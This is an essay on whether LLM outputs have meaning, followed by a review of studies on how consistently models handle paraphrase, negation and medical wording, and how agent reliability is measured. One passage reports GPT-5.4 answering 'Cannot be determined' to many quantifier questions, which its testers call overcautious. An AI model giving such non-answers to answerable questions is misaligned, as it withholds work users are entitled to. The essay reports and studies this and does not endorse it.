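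This is persuasive if "significance" refers to importance, but too strong if it refers to meaning. A letter lost in the post still has a meaning, and so does a fire notice in a building that never catches fire. Legg mentions that some scholars of Peirce would count possible interpretations as well as actual ones. She answers that calling a sign usable means little if nobody would use it in any circumstances. That is fair, but people *would* understand the lost letter if they found it, because it is written in a language they use every day.

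The number of users matters less than Legg's argument suggests. If fifty botanists rely on a label every day, its use is as definite as if fifty million people did. So a popular chatbot's words are no more meaningful than those of a little-known rival.

Her emphasis on later interpretation does help with the puzzle of "Marion Starlight", GPT-4's invented name for someone who could be either Robespierre or Saint-Just. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens after someone uses a word can help determine what it referred to. If the user replies, "Did Starlight and Saint-Just die on the same day?" and the conversation continues on that basis, Starlight is not Saint-Just, and Robespierre is the obvious choice. The conversation settles the reference, even though GPT-4 might not have meant either man when it produced the name.

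### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The history of OpenAI's GPT-4o illustrates how little we may learn about meaning from whether a model is kept. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around it and others because they missed its warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, explaining that very few people still chose it.

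The return of GPT-4o is a good example of a developer keeping a system because people had built their habits around it. Yet the meaning of GPT-4o's words did not change when OpenAI withdrew the model or brought it back. If GPT-4o had written someone a recipe for lentil soup, the recipe would mean the same after February 2026 as before. ChatGPT continued, OpenAI kept producing models, and people kept asking chatbots for recipes. If use gave the recipe its meaning, it was the use of English, or perhaps of chatbots in general, rather than of one particular set of weights.

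The reasons for keeping and dropping the model also had little to do with whether its states tracked the world. Users can stay with a model because it is accurate, but also because they like its manner or its flattery. When most users move to a newer model, the old one remains just as accurate about facts such as the capital of Spain.

### Lasting for other reasons

A company may also keep a system for reasons other than how well its actions match what customers want. Suppose the streaming service's model closes the wrong account more often than the clerks used to. The manager might still keep it if it costs a tenth as much, if the contract has two years to run, if the staff are used to it, or if nobody remembers how the old system worked. Customers might put up with the mistakes to keep their viewing history.

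To rule out such explanations, we would have to show that the company would change or drop the model if its actions stopped matching the customers' wishes. The manager's past decisions would be some evidence. If she had the model retrained whenever it confused pausing with cancelling, she kept it partly because it got that distinction right. If she acted only when the supplier raised its prices, that accuracy probably wasn't part of her reason for keeping it.

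A practice can benefit both sides for centuries without giving anyone true beliefs. Astrologers earn a living from horoscopes, and readers find them entertaining or comforting, but few people keep reading them because past predictions came true. A sentence like "You will meet someone important this week" is still meaningful, because its words have ordinary uses outside astrology. Astrology is therefore no great problem for Millikan's account of ordinary words, but it is a problem for anyone who infers from a system's survival that its states or sentences track the facts. People could keep an LLM for the same reasons they keep reading horoscopes.

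Peirce believed that a large enough community would correct its use of signs in the long run, and Legg cites Wikipedia's growing accuracy as support. The persistence of astrology suggests that time and a large community are not enough. Wikipedia's editors ask for sources and undo one another's mistakes, whereas horoscope readers seldom keep a record of failed predictions. Peirce could reply that he meant people who investigate, and that reading a horoscope isn't investigating. But then the correction comes from checking and from what people do when a check fails, and using signs doesn't guarantee that people will do either.

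### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, who criticised success semantics, also objects to treating reliable use as enough for meaning. He imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as any person, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. It also cannot give "That's red" as a reason for anything or justify saying it.

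Brandom argues that asserting something means making a commitment. Someone who says "The traffic light is red" also commits herself to its not being green, and others can ask what entitles her to say so. People in a conversation keep track of who is committed to what and who is entitled to it, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. A parrot can make the same sounds without taking part in scorekeeping.

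A chatbot has one advantage over the parrot. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that when an LLM produces "The capital of France is Paris", the answer supports some inferences, such as that Paris is in France, and blocks others, such as that Lyon is the capital. The model can also adjust its answer when someone corrects it. A critic who compares LLMs with the parrot must therefore base the comparison on their lack of accountability. If the service's model gives a customer the wrong date, it faces no consequences and may give a different wrong date to the next customer who asks.

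Fenoglio uses Brandom's theory to argue that communication between people and LLMs is asymmetric in three ways:

- People alone enforce the standards by which an output is correct or incorrect.
- People alone are accountable for what follows from it.
- An output has standing in a conversation only if people take it up.

According to Fenoglio, no increase in ability would change this, because taking part in a practice of giving reasons depends on one's position. Similarly, a spectator who judges every offside correctly is still not the referee, because nobody has given him the authority or will hold him responsible for a bad decision. Fenoglio therefore denies that any test of a model's behaviour could show that it has the required position, but leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems one.

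The point about accountability is convincing for current models, but the other two are more doubtful. If the service's model closes an account by mistake, the customer's television stops working whether or not anyone has read the model's output. Models also point out users' mistakes and grade other models' answers. Fenoglio can say that these are corrections only because people accept them as such. But this is a claim about authority, and it doesn't show that the model's words or states have no content, just as the spectator's opinion is still about offside even though it doesn't decide the call.

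### Borrowed meaning and shared norms

Floridi and colleagues think that any meaning in an LLM's output is borrowed from people. When Alice writes "Snow is white", she makes a claim about snow and can be asked to defend it. An LLM, they argue, can only recombine material from sentences that people have written, as if all those sentences were in quotation marks.

They express the conditions for a good answer formally. Let h be a person's situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. P_AI(h) is the set of propositions she would take from the model's output, and P_human(h) is the set that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. The model's answer is sound if

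P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Anything outside the second set counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. Floridi and colleagues conclude that LLMs contribute nothing to the connection between language and the world, and can only lose some of what people have established.

This goes too far if models can help create new conventions, such as typing "agent" to reach a member of staff. Borrowing is also less unusual than Floridi and colleagues imply, since children get nearly all their words from other people. A better contrast is that children grow up to be producers in Evans's sense. They can go outside, look at the snow and correct what others have said about it, which a model with access only to text cannot do.

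Reto Gubelmann takes the opposite view, that LLMs do fall under the norms of a linguistic community. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak 2025) summarises him as holding that what people say gets its meaning from the practices of the community, not from links between words and things. These practices leave traces in the training text that a model can learn from, so on his view the symbol grounding problem does not arise for LLMs. According to Floridi and colleagues, Gubelmann also appeals to post-training, in which people's feedback makes the model take part in some of these practices.

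Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, develop a similar idea with the help of Brandom's theory. They interpret negative feedback in training as a sanction, like the disapproval that people show when someone misuses a word. In the procedure they describe, raters compare different replies to the same prompt x. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply y₁ a higher score r than the rejected reply y₂. It does so by minimising

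L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

where E is an average over the comparisons and σ converts the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. Developers then train the LLM to produce replies that get high scores. Arai and Tsugawa argue that people and models thereby establish what is correct within a shared practice.

Floridi and colleagues reply that an LLM cannot treat the score as a *reason*, or consider whether to accept it. The formula partly supports this reply, because it records which response people preferred but not why. A clerk corrected by a manager can ask what was wrong, and may even show that the manager was mistaken, but a model has no opportunity to object when training changes its weights. Young children also learn from plain approval and disapproval, but we don't hold them to everything they say, and we begin to do so as they learn to ask for reasons and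 argue back.

Arai and Tsugawa point out that if every training text said apples were rainbow-coloured, a model would probably say so too. They then defend a theory on which truth depends on agreement among language users, which is awkward because people can agree on something false. If Wittgenstein's builders all agree that a cracked slab is sound, it may still break when they put weight on it. Shared norms can explain what "sound" means without making everything the builders agree on true.

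Leighton distinguishes *responding to* norms from *owning* them, which lets us accept the better part of both views. A model responds to norms when it adjusts to correction and keeps a conversation on track. To own them, it would have to treat its claims as commitments for which others could hold it accountable. Leighton thinks LLMs only respond to norms, but that their outputs can still be meaningful in use. Officials and actors often say words whose meaning depends more on an institution than on their private intentions, as when a judge says "I hereby sentence you". If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on paper, a passer-by can still read it and take an umbrella.

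### Who answers for what a model writes

People and institutions can supply the accountability that a model lacks. *Denotation Without Answerability* discusses a lawyer called Lee who cited a nonexistent case, "Matter of Bourguignon", in a court brief after a language model produced the name. Lee was answerable because she had cited the case without finding and reading the court's opinion, and because she belonged to a profession that could expel her, while the model had no licence to lose. But the citation was open to challenge as soon as it appeared in the brief, because anyone could check whether the case existed.

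Tools can do some of this checking earlier. The essay argues that a model with access to a database of cases, a camera or a laboratory instrument can be part of a larger system that facts can correct. A model on its own cannot check that a case exists before naming it, but a legal research tool can look up every citation before a lawyer sees it. On this account, we should judge the trustworthiness of the whole system, including the people who use it and the procedures they follow.

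The streaming service could provide a similar arrangement. When its model writes "Your subscription ends on 1 March", the customer can ask the company why, and the company can check her account, correct the date or refund her. Unlike the parrot's "That's red", the sentence then has someone committed to it who can be asked for reasons.

One might object that this makes the company the speaker and the model its instrument, like the machine that prints its letters. Stone and Stojnić noted that no engineer decides what a chatbot will refer to in a particular conversation, so the company doesn't choose the chatbot's words as it chooses those of a form letter. It can still take responsibility for them, as organisations regularly do for words that nobody in charge chose. If a clerk promises a customer a free month without asking anyone, the company may have to honour the promise because of the position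 it has given the clerk. It can give a model a similar position without supposing that the model intends anything.

Sometimes nobody takes responsibility for what a model writes, as when an anonymous account posts its output on a forum. Readers could still understand a post that said "The bridge is closed" and go to the bridge to check, just as they could if a stranger had painted the words on a wall. The post would seem to mean nothing if Brandom's conditions applied to every meaningful sentence, so his objection is stronger as an account of what it takes to make a claim than of what it takes for a sentence to have meaning. But the readers can't ask anyone how the writer knew, or hold anyone responsible if they take a long detour and the bridge turns out to be open.

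## How reliably models tell meanings apart

Whatever gives words their meaning, people can rely on a model's words only if it reliably tells meanings apart. Recent studies have tested whether a model's answers stay the same when only the wording changes, and whether they change when the meaning does.

### One question in many wordings

Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer to differently worded questions that mean the same. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, proposed testing consistency across languages as well as wordings. Their idea comes from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase or translate each question itself, and then compared its answers to the two versions:

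C = (1/n) Σᵢ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*)

Here rᵢ is the answer to question i, rᵢ* is the answer to the new version, and f is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. The score measures only agreement, so a model that names Marrakesh as Morocco's capital in both English and German is consistent, although the capital is Rabat.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on English paraphrases. They took questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH-500 (harder maths). They prepared the paraphrases in three steps:

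1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question, following a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or adopting a tone such as casual or formal.
2. The researchers discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program checked that the two versions implied each other.

People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers used deterministic decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, so that random sampling would not affect the results.

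Rewording the questions usually changed a model's average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but individual answers changed much more. For up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets received conflicting grades. Gains and losses cancelled out in the averages. Qwen-3 1.7B, for example, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority vote, yet its grade changed on 23% of the questions.

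The highest figures come from very small models. Graders could mark answers to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model also counted as inconsistent if it guessed wrongly in one wording and declined to answer in another. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting grades on 47% of the SimpleQA questions even though it got only about 1% of them right. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, had conflicting grades on anywhere from 3% of questions (GSM8K) to 14% (SimpleQA). All 13 models are older and weaker than the best models of late 2026.

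### Right at least once and right every time

Faghih and colleagues also counted how many questions a model answered correctly in at least one wording, and how many it answered correctly in every wording. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gets wording j of question i right and 0 if it doesn't. For N questions, the two shares are:

A_any = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

A_strict = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

Suppose that the streaming service tests its model on ten questions in three wordings each, with these results:

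| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six easy questions | right | right | right |
| When does my plan end? | right | wrong | right |
| Can I pause for a month? | wrong | right | right |
| Is there a fee for leaving? | right | right | wrong |
| Can I share my account? | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model gets eight of the ten questions right in each wording, so the service would measure 80% accuracy whichever wording it used. But the model gets nine questions right in at least one wording (A_any = 90%) and only six right in every wording (A_strict = 60%). Faghih and colleagues call the difference between A_any and A_strict the reliability gap, which is 30 points here.

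GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, 85.7% in at least one wording and 58.5% in every wording. The 58.5% figure would understate how often a single customer gets a correct answer, since that customer asks a question in only one way. It matters more to a company whose customers ask the same thing in many ways. On about 27% of these questions, some customers would get a correct answer and others wouldn't.

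Both shares also depend on how many wordings the researchers try. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each wording right, it will get all three of three wordings right 73% of the time (0.9³), but all nine of nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The choice of wordings also matters. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program trained to write paraphrases that expose inconsistent answers. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on any one of its paraphrases, but they still failed fairly often on at least one of five.

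### The same patient in different words

A patient may say "heart attack" where a doctor writes "myocardial infarction", and a medical model should reach the same diagnosis either way. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do, using 200 multiple-choice questions from the medical datasets MedQA and DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or turning active sentences into passive ones. The answer options stayed the same.

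The researchers checked the rewordings with three models that classify whether one text implies another. They kept a rewording only if at least two of the models classified it and the original as implying each other. Comparing vectors would have worked poorly, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score. After two language models and a clinician reviewed the results, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained.

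Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 small open models on these reworded questions, nine of them with extra medical training. Between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed the model's answer, depending on the model and dataset. On 15% to 37% of the questions, the model was right for some wordings and wrong for others. Reframing the question and using everyday terms caused many of the changes, but abbreviations and passive sentences usually mattered less.

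Medical training didn't reliably make the models more consistent. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the highest accuracy on MedQA, 72%, but whether it was right depended on the wording for 37% of the questions, the largest share of any model. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the smallest share, 15%, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, so much of its consistency came from answering the same questions wrong in every wording. High confidence didn't mean the answers were right, either. One model gave its chosen answers on MedQA an average probability of 90%, but only 40% of them were correct.

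Some of the inconsistency came from compression. The researchers stored each weight in only 4 bits to save memory. When they ran LLaMA3.1-8B at full precision, the share of DiagnosisQA questions on which its correctness varied fell from 20% to 12%. Compression made much less difference to some of the other models. The study gives good reason to test a small medical model on patients' own words before using it, but it is weak evidence about much larger models.

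### What "not" changes

When a customer writes "please don't cancel", the model needs to take account of the word "don't". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" For each ordinary question that a model answered correctly, they checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated one.

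The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always named the right kind of thing, such as another city. The open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, even though knowing that Madrid is Spain's capital should make it easier to avoid saying "Madrid".

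These are strange questions. Someone who asks what is *not* the capital of Spain may have mistyped, so a helpful clerk might also answer "Madrid". We would need people's answers to the same questions to know how much worse the models are.

Models do much better when a negation only reverses a yes-or-no answer. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four variations of each. One variation negates the question, so "Is the ground wet?" becomes "Is the ground not wet?" and the answer reverses. The models answered both the original question and its negated version correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

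The models had more trouble with some changes that should not affect the answer. "If it is raining, the ground is wet" is logically equivalent to "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining", but GPT-5.4-mini got both versions right for only 72% of such questions. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6%. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step, got all five right for 96.9%.

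When Gu and Chen let GPT-5.4 reason at length, its overall consistency stayed at 86.6% because a large gain offset a large loss. Its consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation, as in "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some". The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen marked all of those answers wrong.

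They call this overcautious, but some of the answers might be defensible. In everyday speech, "all the guests are vegetarians" suggests that there are guests, and therefore that some guests are vegetarians. In modern logic, this conclusion doesn't follow unless we add that there are guests. If some of the questions relied on the everyday assumption, the model would have lost marks for following modern logic.

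*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar difficulties with statements about which things are in front of or behind others. Reordering the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but completely rewriting them lowered it by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for GPT-5. Negation made all four tested models less consistent.

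Mistakes about negation matter most when users tell a model what not to do, because they have a good reason to include the "not". According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Elkins and Chun found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

### Word senses and who did what to whom

The same verb can describe different actions, such as pushing a trolley and pushing an attacker to the ground. Rinaldi, Varvara and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Models, Prompting Strategies, and Task Formats*, gave eight models sets of four Italian sentences about pushing and similar actions. Three sentences in each set described the same kind of action, and the model had to find the one that didn't. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, was right 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a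 program that always picked the position where the odd sentence appeared most often.

Rinaldi and colleagues also asked the models whether two sentences described the same kind of action. Most models did better on pairs with different verbs than on pairs with the same verb, which suggests they relied partly on the words, not just the actions. Llama 3.1 was an exception when given the longer instructions, perhaps because these mentioned that one verb can describe several actions.

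Word order can change the meaning too. "The author was saved by the lawyer" means much the same as "The lawyer saved the author", whereas "The author saved the lawyer" reverses the roles. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to rate how similar such sentences were, then compared the ratings with the internal vectors of four older models, including BERT and Llama 2, that had only been pretrained.

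People's ratings reflected who did what to whom, while the models' vectors mostly reflected whether two sentences had the same grammatical structure, regardless of these roles. However, some attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another, reliably tracked the roles. This information influenced the models' overall representation of a sentence less than it influenced people's judgements.

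A researcher writing in the Sun Journal describes another comparison with people, which tested models on 1,789 pairs of nouns that people had already rated for how much sense they made. People gave "cake apple", a reversal of the familiar "apple cake", a very low rating, but every model rated it as more meaningful than 95% of people would. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did better than other models when they only had to answer yes or no, though still much worse than people. The researcher suggests that the models were too creative, since a beach covered with balls *could* be called a "ball beach". A model that rates almost any phrase as meaningful may also fail to detect when a customer's message is nonsense.

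### What has improved

Stronger models are usually more consistent. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, the grade changed on 12.7% of GSM8K questions for GPT-3.5 and 3.1% for GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 answered 30% of the questions correctly in every wording, and GPT-4.1 answered 59%.

Step-by-step reasoning also often helps. With it, Qwen-3 32B answered 70% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording, up from 44% without it, although the higher figure covers fewer questions. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about causes in almost the same way across eight versions of the task, including some with abstract or irrelevant content. Many of the other models became more consistent when they reasoned step by step.

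But reasoning can make a model less consistent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge videos of robots against written instructions. Turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrased instructions but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of about 15 points with reasoning on, the largest drop among the leading models in the test.

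The results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 show that unusual negations were still a problem in autumn 2026. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence on paraphrases. It describes dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 reworded prompts, the researchers found no reliable shift in how often four models prioritised the dog or its counterpart in other dilemmas.

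That result concerns overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, for example, adding irrelevant statements changed 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Its accuracy hardly moved, even though more than a quarter of its answers changed.

### Missing meaning or unreliable retrieval?

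When a model answers a question correctly in one wording but not in another, it may not have understood the question, or it may have the information but fail to retrieve it. Faghih and colleagues favour the second explanation. A model is very unlikely to guess an answer such as the name of a city by luck, so a correct answer in any wording suggests that the information is somewhere in its weights. GPT-4.1 answered at least one other wording correctly for 45% of the TruthfulQA questions it failed in the original wording. It can't simply have memorised the published questions, because then it would have done better on the original wording.

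This is good evidence that the model has stored the information, but perhaps not as a single fact that every wording of the question should retrieve. It may instead have learned several associations, each of which depends on certain phrases. Faghih and colleagues tried a remedy that helps to test this, having seven models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. If the models had stored the answers but couldn't always retrieve them, the extra wordings should have turned wrong answers into right ones.

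Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but mostly because they answered more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by about two percentage points, and its wrong answers stayed at 50%. So the experiment only weakly supports the retrieval explanation.

The evidence from inside the models is stronger, at least for negation. Yoon and colleagues found that adding "not" shifted vectors in Gemma 3 12B in much the same direction whatever the question was about. When they subtracted this shift in cases where the model had correctly changed its answer, the model went back to its original answer in up to 49% of them. The shift normally weakens the model's support for the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthens its support for an alternative, such as "Paris". The model repeats "Madrid"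 when its support for that answer is too strong for the shift to overcome.

The model seems to represent this distinction but doesn't always use it. Similarly, Denning and colleagues found attention heads that tracked who saved whom even though the sentence's overall vector mostly didn't. Neither finding shows that every inconsistency has the same cause. Researchers could investigate other cases with the probes and interventions they use for grammatical number. Suppose they find an internal state that appears in the wordings a model gets right. If the state is weak in a wording the model gets wrong, and strengthening it corrects the answer, the model probably had the information but failed to use it. If the state is absent, the model may never have connected that wording with the fact.

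People are inconsistent too. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 54% of Americans with an opinion thought their country should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% thought it should not allow them. We don't usually conclude from this that Americans don't know what "forbid" means. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. This is a lot like answering "Madrid" when the question contains a "not". A familiar answer comes to mind so easily that people overlook the word that makes it wrong.

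So inconsistency alone doesn't show that a speaker lacks the meaning of a word. But a person who knows the capital of Spain will normally name it however we ask, whereas a model sometimes answers one wording correctly and another incorrectly. People who see both wordings together can also notice a conflict between their answers. Someone who wants to forbid speeches but also to allow them will usually admit that one answer is wrong. Tests of models mostly present each wording separately, so the model has no chance to correct a conflict. For a fair comparison, researchers could ask people the same questions weeks apart, then show both people and models their conflicting answers and see which ones they correct.

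## When a distinction is reliable enough to act on

A model that sometimes changes its answer when the wording changes can still be good enough for many jobs. Whether to act on its answers depends on how often they are right, what we gain when they are right, and what we lose when they are wrong.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a customer writes "I'm done with this", and the streaming service's model interprets the message as a request to cancel. The service can close the account automatically or pass the message to a clerk. Let p be the probability that the model's interpretation is correct. Compared with using the clerk, closing the account gains G if the model is right and loses L if it is wrong. On average, closing the account is worth

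pG − (1 − p)L

This is greater than zero when

p > L / (G + L)

If closing the right account saves £5 of a clerk's time and closing the wrong one costs £95 in refunds and lost business, the threshold is 95 / (5 + 95), or 95%. If the service closes the right account 95% of the time, then in every 20 closures it saves £5 on 19 and loses £95 on one, on average, so it breaks even.

The same interpretation can justify one action but not another. If correctly pausing an account also saves £5 but a mistaken pause costs only £10, the threshold for pausing is 67%. A service that is 80% sure a customer wants to leave could therefore pause the account and ask what she wants, but it shouldn't close the account.

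An undo button lowers the threshold by making mistakes cheaper. If customers can reopen a closed account with everything intact, a mistaken closure might cost only £5, and the threshold falls to 50%. But if one customer in ten doesn't notice the mistake in time, and the service still loses £95 on each of those, the average loss per mistake is £14 and the threshold is 74%.

A cheap check can help just as much. Suppose the service asks customers to confirm that they want to close their account for good. The question costs 50p per request, because it annoys people, and it prevents 90% of mistaken closures. Acting is then worthwhile when

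5p − 0.1 × 95(1 − p) − 0.5 > 0

which means that p has to be above 69%. The service should ask the question even if its model is already 95% reliable, because asking turns an average gain of nothing into one of about £3.78 per request. Asking stops being worth 50p only when the model is right more than 99.4% of the time.

Whether to act on a model's reading of a message depends on how likely that particular reading is to be right, which can differ a lot from the model's average accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 99% of clear requests, which make up four fifths of the total, and 54% of unclear ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which is too low for closing accounts without a check. But if the service can tell the clear requests from the unclear ones, it can automate the clear ones and send the rest to a clerk.

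Whether a chatbot is reliable enough to use also depends on whose gains and losses we count. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for travel to a funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his trip, so he bought a full-price ticket. The airline refused the refund, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that he should have checked elsewhere. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. If the airline had won, its customers would have had to pay for such mistakes, and a chatbot too unreliable for them could still have been good enough for the airline. The ruling made part of the customer's loss the airline's loss, so the airline needs a more reliable chatbot than it otherwise would.

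### Errors over many steps

Many tasks take more than one step. If each step has an independent probability p of being right and nobody corrects any mistakes, the probability that all n steps are right is pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To get through all 50 steps 95% of the time, it would have to be right at about 99.9% of them.

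A less reliable model can achieve the same result if its mistakes are corrected. Suppose a check after each step finds and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing without a mistake rises from 61% to 95%. A check at the end also helps if it recognises a failed attempt and the model can start again. A second attempt would raise the success rate from 61% to about 84% if it didn't tend to repeat the mistakes of the first.

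That condition often fails. Suppose one model checks another, and each misreads 1% of messages. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same message once in 10,000 messages. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong once in 200 messages, which is 50 times as often. Rabanser and colleagues warn that language models often share training data and tend to fail together, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it looks. When one model works from another's output, a single false statement can also become an assumption that every later step relies on.

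Mistakes within one task can also depend on each other, so the 61% figure doesn't apply to every long task. In an extreme case, a model might get every step right in 99% of its attempts and every step wrong in the other 1%. It would get 99% of steps right, like the first model, but would complete 99% of its tasks. In other cases, one mistake makes the next more likely. Soon after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, users found that it became erratic in long conversations, and Microsoft limited their length. We can infer little about a long task from a per-step error rate unless we also know how the errors are related and which of them the model or somebody else will correct.

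### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer who might want to change a booking or get a refund, and it succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that may require an agent to search the web, read files and write code.

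They ran each task five times, and also tested the agents with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are their own example of two wordings that an agent should treat alike. Their twelve metrics fall under four headings:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
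| Robustness | How much of an agent's accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

To measure outcome consistency, they calculate the share of successful attempts at each task, p̂ₜ, and average the following score over all T tasks:

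C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can therefore score very differently. An agent that always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four scores 1, while an agent that completes each of the ten tasks in three of five attempts scores 0.04. The first agent is much easier to use, because a company can give it the six tasks it can do and leave the other four to its staff.

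With only five attempts, however, the scores are a little too high. If every outcome were a fair coin toss, an agent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five tosses never split evenly and sometimes all come out the same.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. They calculate safety as

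1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

with a severity of 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for medium ones and 1 for the most serious. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99, and averaging that with its other scores would probably make it look *more* reliable. So they report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a reason for concern in itself.

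Even the separate safety score can hide how severe an agent's violations are. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that causes a disaster in 1%, because 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 × 1. This scale treats a disaster as only four times as bad as a minor violation, but deleting a company's database could easily cost thousands of times as much as misfiling a document. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent should look at the frequency and severity of its violations separately, and set the threshold based on their own costs.

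### What the measurements found

The models came out between March 2024 and May 2026. Over that time accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Models that reason step by step were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

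Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but some were much more sensitive than others to reworded instructions. When the researchers added typos and casual phrasing, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few possible actions, so it often picks the right one even if it slightly misreads the request, whereas an agent that misreads a research question can start the wrong search, which affects every later step. The streaming service's model also chooses among a few actions, so it may also cope well with rewording.

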